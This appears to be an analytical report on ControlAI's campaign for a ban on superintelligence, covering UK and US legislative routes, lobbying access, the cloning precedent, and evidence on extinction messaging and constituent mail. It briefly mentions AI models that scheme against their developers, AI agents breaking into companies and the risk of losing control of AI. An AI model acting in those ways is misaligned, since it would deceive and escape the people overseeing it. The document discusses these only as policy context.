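On September 8, 2026, Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The bill would create new crimes to enforce the ban and require the government to seek a worldwide one. Figueiredo (2026) reported that day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government wouldn't support the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills like this, from members outside the government, very rarely become law.

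A broader AI bill hasn't appeared either. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation. The government replied on November 20, stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees, that humans must stay in control of AI. He indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. As of December 2, there was no timetable for such a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

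Burnham's evidence also gives some idea of who can change a prime minister's mind. In the transcript published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he quoted a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham said that people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him they were worried too. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had learned of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

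He also mentioned comments "from various quarters", which could include ControlAI's supporters. The group had briefed the prime minister's office by May, apparently before Burnham took over. But the people he named were government experts, company leaders and other heads of government, who can all reach a prime minister without first gaining the support of 46 MPs.

### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

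The review by lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety, on subjects including climate change, Palestine and a referendum on leaving the European Union. It records how many people each campaign recruited, how long that took, how many staff worked on it, how demanding the request was and how familiar the issue was at the start. The review concludes that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources and advantages.

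They aren't neutral judges. They have ties to ControlAI through Torchbearer Community, and they disclose that they got some of their data from ControlAI's staff and let the group comment on a draft. But they compared ControlAI with well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which is a harder test than a comparison with typical ones.

Some of the eight are poor comparisons, however. Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and a Palestine campaign signed up 1,152 local councilors, but neither had quite the same aim as ControlAI. ControlAI's total also combines MPs with peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Its result is less impressive if we count only MPs, who decide whether a government survives.

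| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

The other campaigns had big advantages over ControlAI's. The Big Ask counted signatures on an early day motion, a sort of petition among MPs that is very easy to sign. The People's Pledge launched when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Parliament had declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began. ControlAI was asking MPs about something most of them had never heard described as a danger, so matching Zero Hour's pace is respectable. But the claim that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest depends on counting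 a peer or a member of the Welsh parliament the same as an MP.

The older campaigns are better examples of how signatures turn into law. Eighteen months after the Big Ask began, the government put a climate bill in the Queen's Speech, its annual list of planned legislation. The bill became law in November 2008. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their leaders to vote for an EU referendum. They lost, but the size of the revolt alarmed the prime minister, David Cameron, who in January 2013 promised a referendum. Both campaigns succeeded once ministers agreed to their demands.

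### Who gets to meet ministers?

The AI industry has much better access to ministers than ControlAI does. In government records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, the same review found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other groups that favor the technology, and about one with ControlAI.

At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 that everyone outside the industry had combined.

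This doesn't mean that industry lobbying was nine times as effective. Ministers are supposed to meet large employers, and a courtesy call counts the same as a serious argument over regulation. The records also leave out informal conversations and meetings with ministers' advisers. ControlAI had chosen to focus on backbenchers, MPs who hold no government post, and nobody has to disclose meetings with them.

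Still, it's a serious weakness in the campaign. An MP who signs the statement can question a minister in the Commons, but the minister may well have talked to Google that week. ControlAI seems to know this. With a larger budget, it plans to spend more of its time in Britain on the executive branch.

### Canada and Germany

ControlAI's work in Canada is the best evidence that its method can succeed outside Britain. One employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Miotti and colleagues say that in one February, this person held more meetings with representatives than any other lobbyist or advocate in the country.

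The Canadian Parliament then held several hearings on AI risks, which ControlAI credits to its briefings. Three people from the group testified, along with Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, and David Krueger of Evitable. That's a good result for one inexperienced lobbyist, because a hearing puts the argument on the public record and lets lawmakers question people who know more than the lobbyist does. But many of the witnesses came from the campaign and its allies, so we can't tell from the hearings how well the argument would hold up against strong opposition.

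Canada's government also controls most of what its parliament passes, so it can hear all of these witnesses and still decline to act. ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign for a ban on superintelligence.

The work in Germany is at an earlier stage. ControlAI had one employee there in March 2026. That month, Andrea reported that the Canadian and German programs had together briefed more than 100 lawmakers, about twice as many as two months before. Most of them seem to be Canadian. So far, ControlAI has reported meetings in Germany but no hearings or legislation.

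### Who can deliver a law?

The British prime minister normally leads the party that holds a majority in the House of Commons. Ministers sit in Parliament, decide most of its timetable, and can usually count on their own party's votes. The House of Lords can amend a bill or delay it for about a year, but it can rarely stop one the government is determined to pass. Backbenchers usually get only 13 Fridays in a session for their own bills, and a few opponents can block most of those bills by talking until time runs out.

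Backbenchers therefore matter mainly when they can put pressure on ministers, by embarrassing them in debates, threatening to vote against them, or persuading them that voters care. In ControlAI's strategy, Miotti and colleagues want enough lawmakers to speak up that the government decides to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence. They don't expect lawmakers to ban it on their own.

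No one in Washington can get a campaign's bill passed into law the way a British prime minister can. The president can't force Congress to vote on a bill, and congressional leaders can't make the president sign one. Even when one party holds the White House and both chambers, its members can refuse to support a bill, because they answer to their own voters and often raise their own money.

Individual members of Congress can do more than individual members of Parliament. They can have Congress's lawyers draft a bill, recruit cosponsors from both parties and look for a larger bill to attach it to. A committee chair can call witnesses, rewrite the bill and send it on to the full chamber. British committees also hold inquiries, and the government can't stop them. But when Parliament's human rights committee wanted an AI law, it could only recommend one and wait for the government to respond.

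Early support can therefore achieve more in Congress than in Parliament. If 46 members of Congress backed a campaign, they might include the chair of an important committee or someone who helps write the defense bill. But the campaign could end up much as NC12 did if all 46 were junior members on the wrong committees.

### What happened with human cloning?

In 2001 Britain and the United States both tried to ban human cloning before the technique worked on people. Scientists had cloned a sheep five years earlier. Almost all members of Parliament and Congress opposed using the technique to make a baby, but they disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to clone human embryos for medical research.

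On November 15, 2001, Britain's High Court ruled that the existing law on embryos didn't cover cloned ones, because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilization. The government introduced a very short bill in the House of Lords on November 21. Peers passed it on November 26, MPs took it through every stage on November 29, and it became law on December 4, 19 days after the ruling.

The Human Reproductive Cloning Act made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place a cloned embryo in a womb. It did not restrict research, because Parliament had voted the previous winter to allow more kinds of embryo research and the government didn't want to reopen that argument. Opponents of embryo research would have preferred a wider ban, but they didn't control the timetable and couldn't delay the narrow one.

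The US House of Representatives had acted first, passing the Human Cloning Prohibition Act by 265 votes to 162 on July 31, 2001. The bill would have outlawed all human cloning, including for research. Members voted 249 to 178 against replacing it with a narrower ban.

In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Democrat, wanted the full ban. Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, both Democrats, had some Republican support for a bill that would ban reproductive cloning but permit cloning for research. Neither side could get 60 votes, and in 2002 they couldn't agree on how to hold the votes. The House passed a full ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155, and the Senate again failed to act. The United States still has no federal statute against cloning a baby.

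The full ban failed in the Senate even though President George W. Bush supported it. Enough senators thought the ban covered too much, and enough others thought the alternative covered too little, that neither could pass. The two groups wouldn't settle for the part they agreed on.

A superintelligence bill could easily fail in the same way. Most members might agree that nobody should build a machine people can't control, but still split over whether the law should cover next year's commercial models. AI would probably be harder to legislate on than cloning because many more companies have money at stake.

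Parliament passed the cloning law in under three weeks because ministers wanted it and had already decided how far it should go. Today's ministers don't want Sobel's ban, so for now his bill has almost no chance.

### Which British methods would work in Washington?

Cold outreach also works well in Congress, as Wasil's mass email showed, and García Martínez's advice about reminders and introductions should apply in any legislature. Briefings need more adjustment, because a British adviser can persuade a politician and ask for a signature at the same meeting, while an advocate in Washington usually has to rely on a staffer to make the case to the member later.

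The signed statement used in Britain would only partly work in Congress. A list of names would make it easier for the next member to sign, as it did in Britain. When ControlAI started, the only sitting legislator anywhere known to have signed a statement on extinction from AI was an American, Representative Ted Lieu of California. But the British text relies on a governing party's promise to regulate, and President Trump has made no such promise. Members of Congress can also cosponsor a bill, so it would be a waste to stop at a general statement.

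Counting every signature equally, as ControlAI does in Parliament, would be a mistake in Congress. It gives staff a clear target, but it also rewards them for signing up whoever is easiest to reach, when winning over a single committee chair could justify a year's work.

Canada may be a better model than Britain for 2027. Democrats will run the committees from January, and ControlAI's Canadian program has shown that a very small team can help bring about hearings. American hearings would probably be tougher, since the AI companies would send their own witnesses.

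In the last step of the British plan, lawmakers persuade the government, which then gets the law passed. This won't work the same way in the US, where a bill would still have to pass both chambers even if the White House supported it. Britain's cross-party list of supporters is helpful, but a Labour government with a majority could pass an AI law without any Conservative votes. In the US Senate, even if every Democrat supported a bill in 2027, they would normally still need four Republicans to end debate on it.

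## Should advocates lead with human extinction?

Advocates who need votes from both parties have to decide what to say in a half-hour meeting. ControlAI says that superintelligence could kill everyone. Others start with issues closer to a member's existing work, such as cyberattacks, weapons, children or jobs, and bring up extinction later or not at all. Both camps often fear extinction, but they disagree about what lawmakers will listen to and what sort of law would result from a campaign focused on other issues.

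### The case for saying it plainly

Miotti and colleagues think lawmakers can easily grasp the danger and haven't acted because nobody has told them about it. They mostly blame the experts, many of whom worry about extinction in private but use softer words in public. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A senator later asked whether he had been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about employment without correcting him, so a politician could reasonably conclude that he hadn't meant the warning.

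Miotti and colleagues also argue that the message advocates choose affects what law they get. A country would give up economic and military advantages under a ban, so officials would look for half-measures at every stage. They think only people who believe human survival depends on the ban would resist these. Someone who just dislikes AI might be satisfied with a rule about deepfakes. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes before mid-2024 and is still proud of that work, but since late 2024 it has talked only about extinction. If its staff spend time campaigning on job loss, AI ethics or autonomous weapons, it counts that as a failure.

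Their cautionary example is the environmental movement, which in their view welcomed anyone with warm feelings about nature and so ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have cut emissions. This history is rather selective. The Big Ask, the campaign that led to Britain's climate law, had the backing of more than 100 organizations, according to lgonza. They joined for many different reasons, but they all asked for the same bill. A broad coalition may therefore be safe enough if its members agree on one specific demand.

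### The case for starting elsewhere

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also take extinction seriously but would rather not campaign on it. They argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They would campaign on jobs and children instead, then use the public pressure to win rules that also reduce the larger risks.

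Security is an easier subject to raise in Congress than extinction, because members can worry about a cyberattack without accepting a new theory. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Senator Hawley sent a letter with 16 questions and called OpenAI's test "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Members can also discuss AI risk in the familiar context of rivalry with China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party where Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe".

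Extinction takes more explaining. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) criticizes two well-known predictions of doom and points out that both depend on AI rapidly improving itself, becoming superintelligent, and turning out to have lethal goals. An advocate who opens with extinction may have to defend each of these claims, while one who opens with Hugging Face can start with something that has already happened.

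In practice the camps overlap. ControlAI's British statement says superintelligence would compromise national security, and its American page uses similar language. The Hugging Face break-in was both a cyberattack and a small failure of control, so an advocate can start with it and move on to superintelligence without changing the subject.

Akash Wasil came to favor something like this, and wished he had stressed loss of control more in his 2023 meetings. In his conversation with hath, he partly blames the AI safety community in Washington, which discouraged newcomers from saying exactly what they believed. Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, many people in the field had assumed that anyone who mentioned extinction to policymakers would look crazy. He also concedes that some insiders would lose influence by being fully direct. His view deserves some weight because he had sat through dozens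 of these meetings, but he had rarely tried the blunter pitch, so he couldn't compare the two.

### How ControlAI makes the pitch

ControlAI's advisers open with the 2023 statement and hand over the list of signatories, rather than starting with the claim that AI could cause extinction. García Martínez explains that a politician would immediately ask how that could happen, and an adviser from a small campaign group doesn't have the standing to answer convincingly. Politicians read the list, and some are surprised to find Bill Gates on it. By the time the adviser explains how people could lose control of an AI system, the politician wants to know what worried the signatories.

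It's a good technique, but an adviser who lets a politician think the signatories endorsed a ban risks trouble if a company lobbyist later points out that they didn't.

The advocate next compares AI with bridges and medicines, whose makers have to prove that they're safe, and argues that if AI is similarly dangerous, the same rule should apply. A politician who disagrees has to argue either that the rules for bridges and drugs are too strict or that AI is different. García Martínez warns that the conversation can turn to bridges and stay there. The comparison also fits licensing better than a ban, since regulators approve drugs that pass their trials. To justify a ban, the advocate has to add that nobody knows how to make superintelligence pass such trials.

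Politicians also need an explanation they can repeat when a colleague asks why they signed. ControlAI's best line is probably "AI is grown, not built", a short way of saying that engineers don't write a model's behavior themselves. Advisers avoid jargon such as "frontier systems" and build up to stranger ideas, such as models that scheme against their developers. They also bring newspaper articles, which politicians often ask to keep.

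García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, adds two pieces of advice. The first is to tell politicians early on what they can do. One parliamentarian had interrupted a briefing to complain that they could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". The second is to give every party the same message, because a politician who notices that it changes with the audience will stop trusting the advocate.

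### Common objections

Politicians who have only used chatbots for simple tasks struggle to imagine them as a threat. ControlAI responds with real examples of alarming AI behavior, though García Martínez jokes that one robot doing a backflip achieves more than any polished pitch. This doubt has probably weakened since 2025, now that AI agents have broken into real companies.

Some defeatist politicians ask how governments could control something as powerful as superintelligence when they can't get videos of suicides off the internet. The advisers reply that this is why governments should act before the technology exists. That's a good argument for acting early, but it won't satisfy someone who doubts that governments can control technology companies at all. Examples of successful bans, such as the British law on human cloning, would help more.

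Others trust company boards to stop a dangerous project. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Advocates can also cite OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he hadn't been candid with it. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Politicians also suspect that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. ControlAI points out that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This makes it hard to dismiss all the warnings as marketing, though people who sincerely believe them could still be wrong.

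### Did talk of extinction win the signatures?

When ControlAI first showed its British statement to some MPs and staffers, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement. The word doesn't scare everyone off, so even a friendly staffer in Washington may be wrong to tell advocates to drop it.

But the signatures can't show that extinction was the best message. The politicians all heard roughly the same pitch, so there is no comparison group that heard only about cyberattacks or children. Those who signed may have cared more about national security or Labour's promise to regulate AI, since the statement mentions both.

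García Martínez's own account suggests other causes. The first ten supporters were very hard to get. Numbers then grew steadily to 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing colleagues, more constituents wrote in, and the campaign sped up. The basic message hadn't changed, so it can't be the main reason for the acceleration. She also credits the visible progress of AI, as well as deepfakes, an issue ControlAI had dropped but which led some parliamentarians to look harder at whether existing laws were adequate.

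### Experiments on messages

The experiment closest to real lobbying is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Some emails told a story, such as how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information, and a control group got only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic competition or ethics.

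The researchers then counted who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economics, and Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that this held in both parties. Advocates evidently don't have to talk about money or China to get an office's attention. But none of the emails mentioned extinction, the study came before ChatGPT, and an office that clicks on a link may not support a bill.

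Trippenbach and colleagues did test messages about extinction, though on the public. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, while those about children also scored well and were the most consistent. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

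Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk isn't an effective theme for the public, but this is a stronger claim than their test supports. This kind of survey ranks messages against each other, so the one that comes last could still persuade a lot of people. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower a theme's score a lot, as happened with mental health. People in their focus groups who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce fewer calls to Congress than its score suggests.

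The survey is a better guide to advertising than to briefings, because an adviser has half an hour to answer questions, while people see an advertisement for only a few seconds. ControlAI wants to do a lot of both, so it would be wise to test its advertisements against ones about jobs and children.

### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

Many critics think that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also thought the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated, though it wouldn't rule out a catastrophe. The article adds that wealthy countries' fears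 about the future can hide suffering elsewhere today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

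The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so "clear" here means that a result was still significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | First test | Repeat, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | +0.25, clear |
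| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | +0.12, not clear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, not clear |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not clear |

Only the borderline result suggests distraction, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. The headlines increased people's worry about existential risk by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

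This is good evidence that a person can worry about both. It is much weaker evidence about Congress, where committees and aides have little time for AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. ControlAI worries about distraction in the other direction, since a hearing on deepfakes uses up time that could have gone to superintelligence.

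### Does it help the AI companies?

Critics also say that talk of doom serves AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful, which attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the AI boom, and that the boom then caused much of the worry. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

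Whether AI companies benefit depends largely on what advocates ask for. A licensing system with expensive audits could protect large firms from smaller rivals. It's harder to see how OpenAI would profit from a ban on superintelligence, which it is trying to build.

Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, complained instead that phrases like "God-like AI" got in the way of an honest discussion of the risks. In her statement to a Senate forum on doomsday scenarios, she recalled fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and halting physics research over those fears would have been a mistake.

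The comparison has limits, because the collider's builders weren't warning that it might kill everyone. Omaar doesn't use it to dismiss the danger. Since experts disagree about advanced AI and policymakers can't tell who is right, she wanted an institute that would watch for signs of AGI and plan a response. At the House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* reports that Omaar's colleague Robert Atkinson gave a similar answer to hers: he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Leading with extinction can therefore win support for research from people who would never vote for a ban.

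### Could the warning start a race?

Some people who share ControlAI's fears think its campaign could make things worse, because a senator who learns how powerful superintelligence would be might decide that America should get it first. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States went on to build one. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he was worried about AI, and OpenAI then sped up the race to develop it.

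ControlAI's supporters reply that entrepreneurs start companies whatever you tell them, whereas many people share a government's decisions and some of them will urge caution. They also say that an AI nobody can control wouldn't give its owner any power. This is a good answer if the senator believes the AI would be uncontrollable, but a senator who believes only that it would be powerful now has a reason to want it built. Advocates who talk about national security without mentioning loss of control run a greater risk of giving senators that reason, which is one of the better arguments for ControlAI's bluntness.

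### Why won't ControlAI oppose data centers?

ControlAI loses allies because of its focus. Many Americans oppose new data centers because of electricity bills, water use or noise, and in December 2025 Senator Sanders called for a national moratorium on building them. ControlAI refused to join in, although it wants to stop superintelligence. Sanders later became the lead Senate sponsor of the kind of ban ControlAI wants.

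Leahy and Alfour think companies would get around a moratorium, partly by improving their algorithms. They cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent now costs about $73. They also point out that data centers are useful for science, business and war, so a country that gave them up alone would be committing "unilateral disarmament".

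The first argument shows that a moratorium wouldn't be enough, but a moratorium could still slow AI development, since a company with better algorithms and more chips will get further than one with better algorithms alone. ControlAI has a stronger reason to be wary. If Congress stopped construction because of electricity bills, companies could offer to pay for their own power, which would satisfy many of the moratorium's supporters.

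Refusing also makes it easier for ControlAI to approach Republicans and defense officials who would never support a halt to construction. A bill will need some of those Republicans in the Senate, so this may be a sensible trade, but nobody has measured how many supporters it gains or loses. Refusing also complicates the briefings, because an aide who hears from ControlAI and a local data-center group in the same week may assume they want the same thing, and the adviser will have to spend part of the half hour explaining why they don't.

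## Do constituents' messages and campaign money move members?

An aide who finds a briefing convincing will still wonder whether voters at home care about superintelligence, and whether a group with money would punish the member for acting on it. Advocates therefore ask constituents to write and call, and in 2026 both sides of the argument over AI rules spent heavily on the midterm elections. Experiments show that constituents can change some legislators' votes and that donors get to meet more senior people, but there is much less evidence about AI.

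### How an office handles a message

Staff first check that the writer of a message lives in the member's district or state, since offices have little reason to answer anyone else. An intern or junior aide then records the subject and the writer's position, usually in a database, and sends a standard reply. About two-thirds of offices compile these records into a weekly report. The report tends to list only the subjects that drew the most mail, so 50 messages about AI could come to the member's attention if they arrive in one week, but may never appear in a report if they are spread over a year. Staff often don't enter social media comments in the database.

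As much as 90% of the mail is template text that an advocacy group wrote and the constituent signed. Staff know how little effort this takes, and they treat effort as a rough guide to how much people care. A letter in the writer's own words, with a personal story, has a better chance of reaching a senior aide or even the member. Such letters are harder to get for a campaign about superintelligence than for one about hospital closures, because no constituent has a personal story about superintelligence yet.

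Surveys of congressional staff may overstate how much constituents influence members, because staff are unlikely to tell a researcher that they ignore the public. About 70% of offices have told researchers that fewer than 50 personalized messages could get an undecided member to consider a request, but considering a request takes little effort. In 2010, 97% of staff said a visit from a constituent would have at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker.

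Mail probably did matter in the 1985 fight over cleaning up toxic waste. The House had passed a generous bill by a large majority in 1984, but the Senate let it die. When supporters tried again after the election, a much weaker bill took its place. The Sierra Club mobilized its members in more than 200 congressional districts, and after five months of pressure the House passed a strong bill, 391 to 33. But many of those representatives had voted for a similar bill in 1984, so the letters reminded them of a position they had already taken. Letters about superintelligence could seldom do the same, because few members have taken a position on it.

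### What experiments have found

It's hard to learn much from cases like this because groups tend to write to legislators who are already likely to listen. Daniel Bergan, a political scientist, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which members of the New Hampshire House would receive emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill. The emails raised support by about 20 percentage points in the votes on whether to shelve the bill and whether to pass it. Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar test in Michigan, where constituents phoned randomly chosen legislators about a school anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it.

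Those are big effects for a few emails or calls, but state legislators are easier to reach than members of Congress. Each of the New Hampshire House's 400 members represents about 3,500 people and has no personal staff, while a US representative has roughly 760,000 constituents and staff who filter the mail. Professional advocates have had less success, even in the states. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, describes four field experiments in two state legislatures, and lobbying had no detectable effect in any of the experiments.

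Mail may work partly by telling legislators something they don't know. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a plan for one-time tax rebates. They sorted the state's 70 House districts into pairs and sent one legislator in each pair the results for his or her district. The legislators who got the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. A few good district polls on AI might therefore do as much as a large email campaign. They would also carry some risk for advocates, since a member might learn that the district doesn't want a ban.

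Congressional offices have room to learn about their constituents' views. In 2016 Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior staff to estimate how many of their constituents supported policies such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. Staff were often badly wrong, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors. Only about 100 people answered, so the survey may not represent Congress well. But aides could easily misjudge constituents' views on AI too, because most of the lobbyists who talk to them about it work for companies.

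Members judge their constituents' views less accurately on unfamiliar subjects. Warren Miller and Donald Stokes found in 1963 that the correlation between representatives' estimates of their districts' views and the districts' actual views was 0.63 on civil rights but only 0.19 on foreign affairs. Superintelligence is probably closer to foreign affairs, since most voters rarely bring it up.

Donors have a more direct advantage. In 2013 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that wanted members of Congress to cosponsor a bill. The group asked 191 offices to meet some of its local supporters, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. It told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. The member or chief of staff took part in the meeting at 8 of the 64 offices that knew about the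 donations (12.5%) and at 3 of the other 127 (2.4%).

The difference is big, but it rests on just 11 meetings, and meeting a member doesn't guarantee a vote. In the survey by Hertel-Fernandez and his colleagues, 45% of staff said they had changed their mind about legislation after a group gave money to their boss.

### What have ControlAI's emails achieved?

ControlAI says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages asking elected officials to support a ban on superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues put the total at over 200,000, from more than 30,000 people, mostly in the United States, an average of six or seven messages each. If all 30,000 were Americans spread evenly across House districts, each district would have about 70 of them. That is more than the 50 that staff say would get their attention, but people sent these messages over many months, with an online tool that makes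 it easy to write to several politicians at once.

The only estimate of what the messages achieved comes from Britain. According to lgonza, ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which led directly to about five to ten signatures on the group's statement. That's one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If 185,000 American messages had worked equally well, they would have persuaded roughly 90 to 185 politicians to sign. ControlAI hasn't announced nearly that many American supporters.

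The British rate may not apply in Congress. A British MP represents about 100,000 people and has only a few staff, so an email is more likely to reach the MP. The British emails supported a short statement that an MP could sign the same day, whereas the American ones support legislation to outlaw something the country's largest companies are trying to build. The estimate is uncertain even for Britain, because nobody compared politicians who got the emails with similar ones who didn't, and some who signed might have done so anyway.

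A rate per email is probably the wrong measure. Fifty constituents could matter a great deal if they all wrote to one undecided member in the week before a committee vote, but they would probably achieve nothing if each wrote to a different member.

### What would $16 million of advertising buy?

Miotti and colleagues want to expand this work on a budget of about $50 million a year, which would also pay for 18 advocates in Congress. About $16 million would buy advertisements. They assume a thousand YouTube views usually cost $9, with a range of roughly $3 to $23. The last column of the table divides the views by the country's roughly 267 million adults.

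| Price of 1,000 views | Views for $16 million | Views per US adult |
|---|---|---|
| $23 | 0.7 billion | 2.6 |
| $9 | 1.8 billion | 6.7 |
| $3 | 5.3 billion | 20 |

Miotti and colleagues also say 60% of advertising money would go to the United States. If the $16 million covers every country, the middle figure drops to four views per adult.

They estimate that people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it, and ControlAI has several messages, so spreading the advertisements evenly would waste most of them. Even at the top of their cost range, they could show a tenth of American adults the advertisements about 30 times each, or a twentieth about 60 times each. The arithmetic is sound, and about 27 million people might learn that some experts fear extinction from AI, but it is unclear whether they would act on it.

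ControlAI would ask viewers to join its mailing list and write to their lawmakers. It had about 180,000 subscribers when Miotti and colleagues wrote the plan, and they think they could reach 2 million supporters within a year. If all the new supporters came from advertising at $9 per thousand views, roughly one in every thousand views would have to produce a supporter. That seems hard to achieve with an advertisement about human extinction, although news coverage and friends would bring in some people for free.

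About 2% of subscribers currently act when ControlAI emails them a request. At that rate, 40,000 of 2 million supporters would write or call, or about 90 per House district if they all lived in the United States. The rate will probably fall somewhat as the list grows, because the first people to join a cause are usually the keenest, but Miotti and colleagues are confident that it won't fall tenfold. If it did, only nine people per district would write or call, and few offices would notice. ControlAI's answer is to concentrate on certain states, perhaps swing states, where a smaller national total could still produce a lot of mail in each office.

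### How likely is the plan to work?

Miotti and colleagues give themselves a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, and estimate that this would rise to about 30% with $500 million a year. Both figures are mostly gut feeling. Two of the plan's three writers guessed separately and got similar answers, but they work together and have seen the same evidence, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

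They did consider what would have to go right:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- The low ends of its estimates, such as views per dollar, turn out to be right.
- The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if it takes more than a year.
- Extinction from AI becomes one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
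- Governments act on an accurate understanding of the danger and don't get distracted.
- The United States, China and other major powers join a ban, or the countries that do join can deter the rest.

If each of these six steps were equally likely once the earlier ones had happened, each would need about a 68% chance for all six to have a 10% chance. At 50% each, the chance of all six would be 1.6%. Breaking a forecast into steps can make it too low, since one can always think of another step. Even so, 68% looks much too high for the last step, because the United States and China could both fully understand the danger and still not trust each other to stop.

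A donor who believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone might pay $50 million for even a 1% chance of preventing it. The 10% figure matters more when the donor is choosing between ControlAI and other groups, but it is a guess by ControlAI's own leaders, so it doesn't help much with that choice.

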